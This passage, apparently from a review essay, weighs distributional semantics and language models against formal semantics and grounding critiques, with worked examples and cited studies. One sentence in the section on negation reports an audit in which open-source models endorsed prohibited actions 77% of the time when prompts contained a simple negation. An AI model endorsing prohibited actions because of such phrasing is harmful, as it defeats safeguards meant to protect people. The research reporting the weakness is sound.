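No available corpus matches an adult's experience in both size and content. The British National Corpus is too small, and only about a tenth of it is speech. Corpora scraped from the web are large enough, but they do not resemble decades of conversation, television and books. BabyLM's standard corpus, which is meant to approximate a child's input, also differs from it in content. Only 29 million of its 100 million words come from conversations with children, and the rest includes film subtitles, children's stories and a simplified Wikipedia.

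The source of the training text seems to affect models less than one might expect. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models got the same score on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia, although in another study models trained on a mixture designed for children did better than those trained on Wikipedia. They argue that a good model of a child should respond to the difference, and infer that children and models learn in different ways. The inference depends on that premise, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much children need speech addressed to them, and that the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, address very little speech to their children.

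Feng and Frank's results suggest that models trained on speech from different homes learn different vocabularies but much the same grammar. They trained 144 small models, each on 100,000 words recorded around one of 16 children. A model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word, or about 1.7 times the probability for each word. About 95% of this advantage came from words that were missing from the model's training text, such as names and household terms. When Feng and Frank kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from up to 18 children, the models got better at predicting the speech of children in general, but their grammar did not clearly improve. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on recordings of this kind made acceptable progress on grammar but did less well on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained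 on artificial dialogue.

A transcript also leaves out what the child was looking at. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between 6 and 25 months of age. The 61 hours of video provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, according to PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* (2024). If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, this is about 1% of his waking life in those months.

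The model has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training moves an utterance's vector closer to that of the frame that accompanied it and away from those of other frames. This is much like word2vec's negative sampling, except that the context of a word such as *ball* is a picture rather than other words. The model learned to match many words from the child's everyday life with the things they refer to, and it could extend some to pictures it had not been trained on.

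Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalize usefully. The result supports him for the names of everyday objects. But matching *ball* to balls is a much smaller achievement than learning the grammar of questions or when to say *the*, and the model received speech as written words rather than a stream of sound. Vong and colleagues combined a single child's language input with pictures, so their study does not separate the effects of the pictures and of learning from one consistent household. It does show that a fairly general learning method can link words to things without trillions of words.

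## Relations, inference and the meaning of sentences

However much text a distributional model processes, it sums up the relation between two words in one number, usually a cosine. People know more about the words than that number can express. Lenci gives the example of *car* and *vehicle*. If John drives a car, he drives a vehicle, but if he drives a vehicle, it may be a van. As with *leash* and *dog*, the distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which way the inference goes. Lenci compares this pair with two others, to which one can add a pair of opposites:

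| Pair | Relation | Does the first imply the second? | Does the second imply the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *buy*, *acquire* | Synonyms | Yes | Yes |
| *car*, *vehicle* | Specific and general term | Yes | No |
| *car*, *van* | Two kinds of the same thing | No | No |
| *hot*, *cold* | Opposites | No, it rules it out | No, it rules it out |

A vector space places related words close together, whatever the relation between them. Lenci concluded in 2008 that distance represents at most an unspecified similarity, and that distributional models described meaning far less adequately than hand-built networks such as WordNet.

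Opposites are the most awkward case because they share so many contexts. Here are some invented counts for three adjectives:

| | water | weather | tea | shiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| cold | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| scorching | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

*Hot* and *cold* have a cosine of 0.98, while *hot* and *scorching* have one of only 0.67. *Hot* and *cold* both describe the temperature of the same things, and only the context word *shiver* distinguishes them. Real models show a similar pattern. *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory* (Boleda, 2020) lists the nearest neighbours of *man* in one of Baroni and colleagues' models. *Woman* comes first, and *lad*, *chap* and *guy* are not among the top five.

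Word vectors contain the difference between *man* and *woman*. Boleda notes that such distinctions appear as patterns spread across the whole vector, and analogy tests work only because these patterns are fairly regular. Cosine similarity hides the patterns because it combines all the dimensions into one number. Some researchers have therefore tried to make vectors represent more than similarity. Vulić and Mrkšić (2017) adjusted them so that *cat* and *animal* point in the same direction but differ in length, which lets a program tell which term is more general. This helps with one relation, but only because the researchers supplied examples of it.

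### From words to sentences

Representing a sentence also requires a way to combine the vectors for its words. Landauer and Dumais proposed adding them. If *dog* is (4, 1), *bit* is (2, 3) and *man* is (1, 5), then "The dog bit the man" is (7, 9). "The man bit the dog" is also (7, 9), because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

In 2008, Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata compared several other ways of combining vectors, including multiplying matching entries, which gives (8, 15) for the biting sentence. The product keeps what the words have in common, since an entry is large only if it is large for every word, but it also ignores word order. Lenci reports that models by Mitchell and Lapata, and by Katrin Erk and Sebastian Padó, could tell the two sentences apart once they included grammatical relations.

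A simple way to do this is to transform each word according to its role before adding. Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, describe a model of this kind for compound nouns:

compound = M × (first word) + H × (second word)

M and H are matrices, grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. The program learns them from existing compounds, M for modifiers and H for heads. In a very simple case, M halves every number and H changes nothing. If *house* is (1, 3) and *dog* is (4, 1), then *house dog* is (4.5, 2.5) and *dog house* is (3, 3.5), so only *house dog* stays close to *dog*.

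Ciapparelli and colleagues compared these models with brain scans of 85 people who had read two-word phrases in four earlier studies. In a region of the left frontal lobe, the multiplication model fitted the activity best, although multiplication, unlike people, cannot distinguish a dog house from a house dog. Presumably this region registers how two meanings overlap, and the brain assigns roles elsewhere or in a way that is harder to detect in such scans.

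*Frege in Space* (2014), by Marco Baroni, Raffaella Bernardi and Roberto Zamparelli, represents nouns as vectors, and words that modify nouns or take them as arguments as operations on vectors. An adjective is a matrix. If one dimension measures professional qualifications and another the wearing of suits, *lawyer* might be (3, 2). The matrix for *fake* could reverse the sign of the first number and leave the second unchanged, so that *fake lawyer* is (−3, 2). Adding the same vector to every noun could not do this, because adding −6 to the first number turns 3 into −3 but turns 5 into −1 instead of −5.

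A transitive verb needs both a subject and an object, so its representation is a three-dimensional grid of numbers. With 300-dimensional vectors, an adjective takes 90,000 numbers and a transitive verb takes 27 million. A program has to estimate these numbers from sentences containing the word.

Such systems never got beyond toy settings, but they did well at capturing how a word's meaning shifts with context, which logical approaches tend to neglect. For example, the *red* of a red cat is closer to orange than the *red* of red paint. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, point out that combining vectors captures such shifts quite well and gives reasonable results for short sentences, but not for longer ones.

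### Order and negation in language models

Transformer language models do not need a separate rule for combining words, because they compute their vectors from the whole ordered passage. It is less clear how they learn what a sentence pattern contributes beyond the words in it. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model first learns a pattern and then tracks the contexts in which that pattern appears, as it would for a word.

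They tested this with an invented language of meaningless tokens. Sequences of seven tokens could contain one of two patterns, BAA or ABA, where A and B each stand for any of 20 tokens. Both patterns have two As and one B, in a different order. Tokens of a type M accompanied BAA, tokens of a type N accompanied ABA, and random tokens filled the remaining places. M therefore occurred with A tokens as often as N did, and the same was true for B tokens, so counts of word pairs could not distinguish M from N. The researchers also added sequences in which M and N appeared together or alone, because otherwise a model could have used the fact that they never occurred together.

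A small masked language model separated A from B after 4,000 training steps and M from N after 39,200. Wang and colleagues then trained a second model on a version of the language in which ABA replaced every BAA. This model never separated M from N, even with 15 times as much training, so the original model must have used the order of the pattern. Across 100 models, the probability of the right type of token also approached one for combinations that did not appear in training.

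This experiment shows that learning from distributions can go beyond pairs of words. In English, the equivalent would be learning that "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" are followed by different stories. But the invented language has only 180 ordinary tokens and no meanings. Wang and colleagues suggest that models repeat this learning process with patterns inside larger patterns, and that this might explain how models reason, but the experiment tests neither idea.

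Word order can also affect a model's vectors less than it affects people's judgments. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with their passives ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and their reverses ("The author saved the lawyer"). People's similarity ratings reflected who did what to whom, while the overall vectors of four models, from BERT to Llama 2, reflected grammatical form. Some attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) did track who did what, whatever the form. The models could therefore extract this information, but it had little effect on how similar the vectors of two sentences were. Similarly, *hot* and *cold* have similar vectors despite their opposite meanings.

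Most of Lenci's objections from 2008 nonetheless no longer apply to current systems. A language model of 2026 can tell who bit whom. It can infer that a car driver drives a vehicle and that a vehicle's driver need not have a car, and it does not treat "The soup is hot" as a paraphrase of "The soup is cold". It can do this because it does not have to derive its answers from the distance between two vectors. Futrell and Mahowald observe that people now have long, coherent conversations with the best models, which would hardly be possible if the models confused opposites or lost track of who did what. They also repeated a test in which *glart* is both the name of some alien creatures and a verb for pleasing, and the model must judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They found the answers from recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude excellent. As with Zimmerman and colleagues'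 invented languages, the models must have worked from the description in the prompt. The old objections still apply to static vectors and to any program that compares sentences only by cosine similarity.

Negation is harder for the models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They looked only at cases in which the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. Four of the models did as follows:

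| Model | Repeated the original answer | New answers of the right kind (e.g. another city) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 87% |

The models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. These figures probably overstate the problem, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a helpful listener might well assume a typing error and say "Madrid". The eight models are also not among the strongest of late 2026.

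In one of the Gemma models, adding *not* moved the vector at the end of the question in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this average shift, the original answer came back in up to 49% of the cases where negation had worked. Here *not* behaves rather like one more vector in a sum. Later parts of the network then weaken the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthen a default alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, this correction fails and the model still answers "Madrid". Research on human readers suggests that people instead recall the original answer in order to exclude it, so knowing the answer well should help them.

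Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that two open models process negation in two ways. Parts of the network suppress what the sentence negates, but a more prominent process builds a vector for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" favours liquids and solids. The wrong answers came largely from attention in the late layers, which relied on simple shortcuts, and accuracy rose greatly when the researchers disabled it. At least some failures therefore arise after the model has processed the negation correctly.

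Wording also affects how models respond to sentences with the same content, although a theory of meaning ought to predict that such sentences have the same consequences. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix or with the word *not*. It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

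### Meaning as truth conditions

Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that Richard Montague founded around 1970 on the work of earlier logicians, makes exactly this prediction. It holds that to know what a sentence means is to know what the world would have to be like for it to be true. "John drives a car" becomes

∃x (car(x) ∧ drive(John, x))

or "there is something that is a car and that John drives". One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. Whatever makes the formula for *car* true also makes the formula for *vehicle* true, since all cars are vehicles. The reverse fails because some vehicles are not cars.

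The same definitions predict that negation reverses the inference. If John does not drive a vehicle, he does not drive a car, but if he does not drive a car, he may still drive a van. Nobody has to learn this separately for *dog* and *animal* or for *rose* and *flower*. The strongest argument for truth conditions is that a theory that derives this pattern explains it, whereas a model that has learned it from examples may only reproduce it. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1972 that "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics."

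Guy Emerson and Ann Copestake tried to meet this demand by building truth into a distributional model. In *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory* (2017), they express questions about meaning as conditional probabilities, such as the probability that *vehicle* is true of something if *car* is. That probability should be close to 1. If 60 of every 100 vehicles are cars, the probability of *car* given *vehicle* is 0.6. These probabilities therefore capture an asymmetry that cosine similarity loses. Emerson and Copestake's method did better than vector models on two datasets that test more than word similarity.

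In *What ever happened to meaning?*, their 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas defend formal semantics without attacking word vectors as such. They object that Futrell and Mahowald treat distributional and formal semantics as rivals. They say formal semanticists have never said much about the meanings of content words such as *lion*, and were wise not to, because nobody knows what concepts are. The concept of a lion must give us some procedure for telling whether something is a lion. Formal semanticists use a placeholder for the concept and study how meanings combine.

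The two sides also disagree about "green tea", which Futrell and Mahowald use to argue that phrases are compositional only to a degree. Green tea is not simply tea that is green, but the phrase is not an arbitrary idiom either. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that every such phrase has an ordinary literal meaning, which in this case could describe tea dyed green, and that many also have idiomatic uses. They hold that an idiomatic use can be more or less similar to the literal meaning, but that composition itself is not a matter of degree. This does not explain how a listener settles on the usual sense, which is easier with knowledge of the words that "green tea" tends to occur with.

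Another reason they care about composition is that they think human thought may consist of discrete symbols that combine by rules, and that formal semantics is a guide to those rules. Researchers have already used formal semantics to build theories of reasoning, which studying usage patterns alone could not provide.

Futrell and Mahowald answer with a comparison from biology. Mendel's laws of inheritance were a great achievement, and the discovery of DNA did not make them obsolete, but it would be odd to count only Mendel's ratios as the study of inheritance. In their view, formal semantics has had real successes with conditionals and with quantifiers, words like *every* and *some*. It left out content words and context because these were too hard to treat rigorously, and language models have now made them easier to study. They think the models may have learned on their own something like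 what *Frege in Space* aimed for, a complete version of Montague's semantics in vectors, and they want researchers to look for it.

They go further and claim that if formal semantic structure is central to linguistic competence, researchers should be able to find it in any system that has the competence. Otherwise formal semantics would be an interesting formal system, "but not a theory of language". This requirement is too strong, because a language model might reach the right conclusions by a route that people do not take, and the absence of Montague's structures from the model would then not be evidence about speakers. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with their own view that a linguistic theory can describe a real pattern in behaviour even if no single mechanism corresponds to it.

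### Expression meaning and speaker meaning

Westera and Boleda reject an assumption that the two sides largely share, namely that a theory of word and sentence meaning must account for entailment. They distinguish expression meaning, which a word or sentence has outside any particular context, from speaker meaning, which is what somebody means by it on a given occasion. In the right setting, a speaker could use "The red cat is chasing a mouse" to describe a red car driving behind a motorbike. Westera and Boleda hold that truth and entailment apply only to what the speaker means. They borrow the philosopher P. F. Strawson's principle that speakers, not words, refer to things.

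Westera and Boleda think that many judgements about truth conditions are judgements about what a typical speaker would mean. Their best example is "Jack and Jill got married". Most people would say it means that they married each other. But adding "to each other" is not redundant, and adding "to their respective childhood friends" is not contradictory. So the intuition that the sentence entails that they married each other is about what a typical speaker would mean by it.

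The meaning of an expression, they argue, is an abstraction over all its uses, since the uses of an ordinary word have no definition in common. A word vector is such an abstraction. It captures the concept of the word *cat*, including how people use the word, rather than the concept of the animal. Although cats are animals, the word *cat* is not the word *animal*, so there is no reason for the vector of *cat* to entail the vector of *animal*. On this view, attempts like Vulić and Mrkšić's to encode such entailments may be useful in practice, but they make the vectors a worse model of what words mean.

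Composition may also belong partly or wholly to speaker meaning. The usual argument for composing expression meanings is that people understand sentences they have never met before. According to Westera and Boleda, however, people understand what somebody would mean by such a sentence. A listener might first work out that the speaker is talking about a particular cat and a particular mouse, and only then combine them into an event. Formal semantics could still describe this later stage.

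Westera and Boleda present their proposal as a defence of Lenci's strong hypothesis, but Lenci claimed that distribution helps to form meaning in the mind, whereas they claim that an abstraction over use is sufficient as a model of expression meaning. They count images and sounds among the contexts of use. Their proposal fits the design of a language model fairly well. The model starts with a static vector for each token and produces an interpretation only in later layers, so its success or failure with entailment reflects the whole system rather than the initial word vectors.

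The proposal is most convincing for words like *cat*, *red* and *game*. It is much less convincing for *not* and *every*, whose uses do seem to share a definable core, which is their effect on the truth of a sentence. If Westera and Boleda move entailment out of expression meaning, it is hard to say what meaning *not* has left. Goodale and Mascarenhas's division of labour is more plausible here, because formal semantics is strongest on words like *not* and *every* and leaves the meaning of *cat* to other theories.

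## What text leaves out: perception, reference and intention

Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that the concept of a lion must give us a way to tell whether something is a lion. A program that learns only from text has sentences about lions but no contact with the animals, so it seems unable to acquire that concept. Critics of distributional semantics call this the grounding problem. Grounding connects words to perception, action and things in the world, and critics disagree about which of these connections matters most. Some argue that words have no meaning if they lead only to other words. Others argue that text omits what people learn through their bodies, gives a program no way to identify the things words refer to, or does not fully reveal what a speaker intends. Answering one of these objections often leaves the others unanswered.

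### Symbols defined by other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up a word, finds more Chinese words, looks those up too, and never reaches anything familiar. Harnad thinks an adult might just manage this, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages using their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks nobody could learn a first language this way.

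Harnad criticized the theory that the mind is a symbol system, in which explicit rules combine tokens purely according to their shapes. An observer can interpret the tokens as being about horses or chess, but that interpretation comes from the observer, much as the meaning of a printed book comes from its readers. Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering questions in Chinese correctly by following rules for manipulating characters, without understanding any Chinese.

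Contreras Kallens and Christiansen apply the dictionary argument to word vectors. Suppose someone knows nothing about *cat* except its word2vec vector. The nearest words are *cats*, *dog* and *kitten*. The neighbours of *cats* include *felines*, and the neighbours of *felines* lead back to *cats*. These neighbours make sense to a human reader only because the reader already knows what cats are.

Harnad's argument applies less directly to vectors than this suggests. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, because their internal patterns do not combine according to a formal syntax, and he proposed them as part of the solution. In his proposal, the mind first forms copies of what the senses receive, which let a person judge how alike two horses look. It then learns which features reliably distinguish horses from everything else, so the person can identify a horse. Definitions can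 then extend the vocabulary, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn *zebra* from "a horse with stripes". Harnad therefore requires direct experience only for the basic words, which is not far from Landauer and Dumais's view that a few words need links to perception and language can supply the rest.

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen reply that distributional models do not have to solve the problem. Following Strawson, they hold that an expression's meaning consists of "general directions for its use", and they locate those directions in a community of speakers. On their view, distributional models capture a "statistical scaffolding", the shared patterns of use that each learner relies on to acquire the language and communicate in it. The models need not represent any speaker's knowledge, just as a theory of aerodynamics need not explain how engineers design aircraft.

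They add a historical explanation of why the models do so well. The people who learn and use a language change it over generations, so its patterns of use come to reflect how people perceive and think. A program without senses can learn these patterns from text, and in that sense its words are partly grounded "by proxy".

This account explains how vectors can match human judgements without resembling human minds. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen want distributional semanticists to stop treating their models as models of cognition, which is a large concession because the strong distributional hypothesis requires them to be that. The account also does not answer Harnad's question of how words can mean something to the system that uses them, as opposed to the community that produced the text.

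### Telling sense from nonsense

The psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson tested the grounding objection in an experiment. They used the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something a thing allows a creature with a particular body to do. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (2000), they argue that a sentence makes sense when the reader can fit the affordances of the things it mentions into one coherent action. Readers know that someone who has waded through a lake can dry their feet with a shirt but not with a pair of glasses, even if they have never read a sentence describing either.

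Their first experiment used 18 short scenarios. In one of them, Mike is walking into a freezing wind, needs to cover his face and cannot afford a scarf. He buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask for the purpose. Glenberg and Robertson used latent semantic analysis to measure how similar each version was to the opening of the story, and how similar the object was to the key word (here *face*). Twenty-four students rated how sensible each version was, from 1 to 7. The averages over all scenarios, for students who rated sensibility first, were:

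| Version | Example | Cosine with the story's opening | Cosine of object and key word | Sensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable | newspaper | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.3 |
| Unworkable | matchbook | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary | ski mask | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.1 |

The cosines did not distinguish the newspaper from the matchbook, but the students did so easily. Their ratings correlated at 0.90 or higher with how easily they could picture the scene, and were not significantly related to the cosines.

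In the second experiment, each object appeared in both a sensible and a senseless sentence, because matchbooks might just be sillier objects than newspapers. Kate can kneel to scrape beer stains off a floor tile but not off a ceiling tile, and she can reach up with a broom to remove gum from a ceiling tile but not from a floor tile. The average cosines were 0.31 for the sensible sentences and 0.30 for the senseless ones, while the ratings were 5.3 and 2.3.

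The third experiment used nouns as verbs with new meanings. In one story, Lori's table slopes because one leg is too short, and she notices a pile of hardbacks. The test sentence is "She booked the leg." After stories like this, 96% of students' paraphrases of the test sentence had the intended meaning. The figure was 13% after stories like one in which Lori hunts for a textbook and bangs her leg on a chair. The cosines between story and sentence were again almost the same.

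These results show convincingly that people can understand new uses of familiar things, but they are weaker evidence about what text contains. Latent semantic analysis represents a sentence as the average of its word vectors, and the rival sentences differed by only a word or two, so their cosines were bound to be close, as Glenberg and Robertson acknowledge. The experiments refute this way of combining vectors but leave open whether a better program could learn from text that newspapers block wind. Glenberg and Robertson also extended their conclusion to HAL without testing it. Curt Burgess, one of HAL's creators, disputed that conclusion in a reply, *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000).

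In 2022 Jones, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural language models in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*. Only GPT-3 distinguished workable from unworkable actions, and it accounted for a third of the effect on human ratings. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, describes similar tests by Glenberg and Cameron Jones, with questions such as whether someone would use a map or a rock to fan a fire. GPT-3 again did better than the older models BERT and RoBERTa, but worse than people.

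*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) offers a simple explanation for such successes, which is that people write about what things are for. Glenberg and Jones expected this source to run out when an object has a use that nobody has described. In The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*, they acknowledged that GPT-4 had improved but gave a new example that defeated it. GPT-4 thought that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. (The bulb works if one turns it upside down.)

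The argument weakens if critics have to find a new example for each new model. GPT-4's mistake in 2023 is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, and the progress from latent semantic analysis to GPT-4 suggests that Glenberg and Robertson underestimated how much a program can learn about affordances without a body. They could still be right that people judge affordances by imagining the action, since a program may reach the same judgement without doing so.

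### How much of perception text contains

The psychologist Max Louwerse has the most direct reply to the claim that text leaves out perception. According to the symbol interdependency hypothesis, which he developed with Patrick Jeuniaux, words link to other words and also refer to things in the world (quoted in Lenci). People talk about the world as they perceive it, so relations among words come to mirror relations among things, and a listener can often rely on the words alone.

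Rolf Zwaan and Richard Yaxley found that people judge *attic* and *basement* to be related more quickly when *attic* appears above *basement* on the screen than below it. This looks like evidence that readers picture a house, but Louwerse found that the word for the higher thing also tends to come first in English text, and that this word order could account for the reaction times. He and Zwaan also estimated the relative positions of American cities from newspaper text, which was possible because cities near each other tend to appear in similar contexts.

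Gabriel Grand and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more widely in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings*. A cosine gives only the overall similarity of two words, but a dolphin and an alligator are alike in size and very different in how dangerous they are. To recover size, Grand and colleagues drew a line through the vector space from words like *small* to words like *big*, and measured how far along it each animal's vector falls:

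size(w) = w · (big − small) / |big − small|

With invented two-dimensional vectors, let *small* be (1, 1) and *big* (4, 5), so that the size line runs in the direction (3, 4). Let *safe* be (1, 4) and *dangerous* (5, 1), which gives the danger line the direction (4, −3). Then:

| | Vector | Size | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| dolphin | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| alligator | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |

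The same vectors put the dolphin level with the alligator in size and far below it in danger. Real vectors also ordered many categories by various features, including animals by size and danger. These orderings correlated with human ratings, though some combinations of category and feature failed. Nobody trained the vectors on these scales, so the information must have been in the text. But people do not necessarily get it from text, since seeing an alligator is a more obvious source.

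Features of concepts that involve the senses or bodily action are much harder to recover from text than other features. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 words by people and by large language models. Some ratings covered properties such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, or through actions with body parts such as the hands, mouth or legs. The models' ratings were closest to people's on properties that involve neither sense nor movement, less close on the senses, and least close on bodily action.

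This pattern fits the idea that text records what people find worth saying. Writers often mention that something is pleasant or dangerous, but seldom describe what the hand does when it picks up a cup. The pattern also fits Lenci and Baroni's finding that distributional models had trouble with the typical colours and parts of objects. However, the ratings measure how people describe their experience of a concept, and a model might encode how to use a cup without matching the average rating of how much the hand is involved.

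Davis and Yee (2021), in *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience*, review evidence that people need their senses to some extent to understand words. When people think about an object's typical colour, they use part of the brain system that they use to see colour. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have difficulty with words and sentences about actions. This is evidence that activity in motor areas is more than a by-product of understanding.

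Most of these effects are small, though. A patient with damage to motor areas does not completely lose the ability to identify a hammer. Davis and Yee's explanation is that knowledge of a hammer is spread over several senses and that people also learn about hammers through language. If so, embodied theorists are right that perception and action contribute to word meaning, but losing one source does limited damage because the others overlap with it. Similar overlap would explain why a model trained only on text performs as well as it does.

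### What images add

Landauer and Dumais suggested adding pictures with and without rabbits to latent semantic analysis. Glenberg and Robertson objected that the program would first have to identify which pictures contained a rabbit, which is the problem it is supposed to solve. Later systems avoid this problem because speakers supply the information. Vong and colleagues trained their model on one child's recordings without labelling the frames that contained a ball. The model learned from people's tendency to say *ball* when one is present. Developers train many larger models in much the same way, on pictures with their captions.

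Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe a 2014 model by Elia Bruni and colleagues that combined pictures and text in a fairly crude way, by adding automatically extracted visual features to ordinary co-occurrence counts. The combined vectors matched human similarity ratings better than either kind of information alone. In Xu's comparison, models trained on both images and text were closer to people on features related to vision than models trained without images. The two groups of models also differed in size and other respects, so the difference in their overall performance is weak evidence that images helped. The gain on visual features is better evidence.

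Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, asked whether multimodal models use pictures as people do. They adapted experiments in which a sentence implies something about an object without stating it. An egg in a frying pan has a different shape from an egg in a carton, and people respond faster to a picture that matches the implied shape. The models were sensitive to implied shape and colour, but not to size, orientation or loudness, and they did not fully account for the human responses. Adding images therefore brings a model closer to people on what pictures show clearly, but it does not supply the weight of a hammer or the effort of lifting a chair, which matter most for Glenberg and Robertson's account.

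### Whether words in text refer

Images bear most directly on Marconi's distinction between inferential competence and referential competence, the ability to name things and pick them out. A text-only model is like Lenci's reader, who has only read about aardvarks. A model that can label photographs of aardvarks has at least part of the referential competence that text alone could not give it.

Recognising aardvarks and referring to them are different abilities. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He could still say "There is an elm in my garden" and be wrong if the tree was a beech, because *elm* meant elms even when he used it. The word gets its reference from his community, which includes people who can tell the trees apart. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside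 the speaker's head.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply externalism about reference to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* People wrote the sentences in a corpus to talk about elms, cities and one another. If a speaker who has only heard of elms can refer to them by taking part in this history of use, a model that learned *elm* from the same community's sentences may be able to do so as well. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer, even if the model has received only text.

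This is a good reply to the claim that text cannot connect a program to the world at all, but it is less clear that the model takes part in the history in the right way. In Saul Kripke's account of how names pass from speaker to speaker, which is the best known, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who doubts that language models refer will probably also doubt that they have such intentions. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy opposed the externalist premise itself in a 2026 rejoinder based on internalism, the view that meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Marconi's distinction still holds, because a model could refer to aardvarks and be no better at recognizing one.

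### What a speaker intends

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a learner given only linguistic form cannot work out meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and a communicative intent. The intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the form, and it is typically about something outside language.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns which replies usually follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, vague praise is a good enough reply. Then a bear attacks, and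 A, who has only a couple of sticks, asks how to defend herself. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words *bear* and *stick* with the things they refer to.

As a prediction about language models, this turned out to be wrong. The octopus overhears two people, while a language model trains on trillions of words, some of them about bears, and a 2026 chatbot would give A usable advice. But Bender and Koller's main point does not depend on the octopus failing. They hold that when its replies do make sense to A, it is because A interprets them. Harnad makes the same point about the book and its readers.

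Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems that learn from form alone, and they allow that a learner could get at meaning to the extent that its data represent communicative intent. Human feedback and tasks that a program can check both add something of this kind, because they train a model on whether its answers did what somebody wanted. Text also contains some of this information, since novels and letters often explain what people meant. The argument therefore applies to fewer systems now than it did in 2020, and it is strongest against pretraining on text.

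### A formal limit

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, treat the question about intention as one about information. Suppose two friends have just had dinner, and one asks the other in Mandarin whether she has any chewing gum, leaving out *you*, as Mandarin allows. The friend knows whom the question is about, but someone who has only the sentence must guess.

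Cheng and Cotterell describe language use as a probability distribution over three things: the intended meaning M, the utterance U, and the context C, which is everything other than the current utterance, including the earlier conversation. They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H and counted in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once someone has the utterance splits into two parts:

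H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part remains even for a listener who has the context. The second is what the context settles and the utterance does not. The theorem says that if there are n possible meanings, a program that receives only the utterance can identify the right one with a probability p of at most

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(n − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability p. Since p is on both sides, the ceiling is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. The reason for the limit is simple. A program computes its internal representation from the utterance, so the representation cannot contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. More training text, a larger network or human feedback cannot add it.

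Suppose a language has ten equally likely meanings, and half of all utterances identify the meaning while the other half leave all ten open. The remaining uncertainty is half of log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits, for which the theorem limits accuracy to about 74%. The best a program can do is 55%, since it gets the clear half right and one in ten of the rest. No program can exceed the theorem's limit, but even the best program may not be able to reach it.

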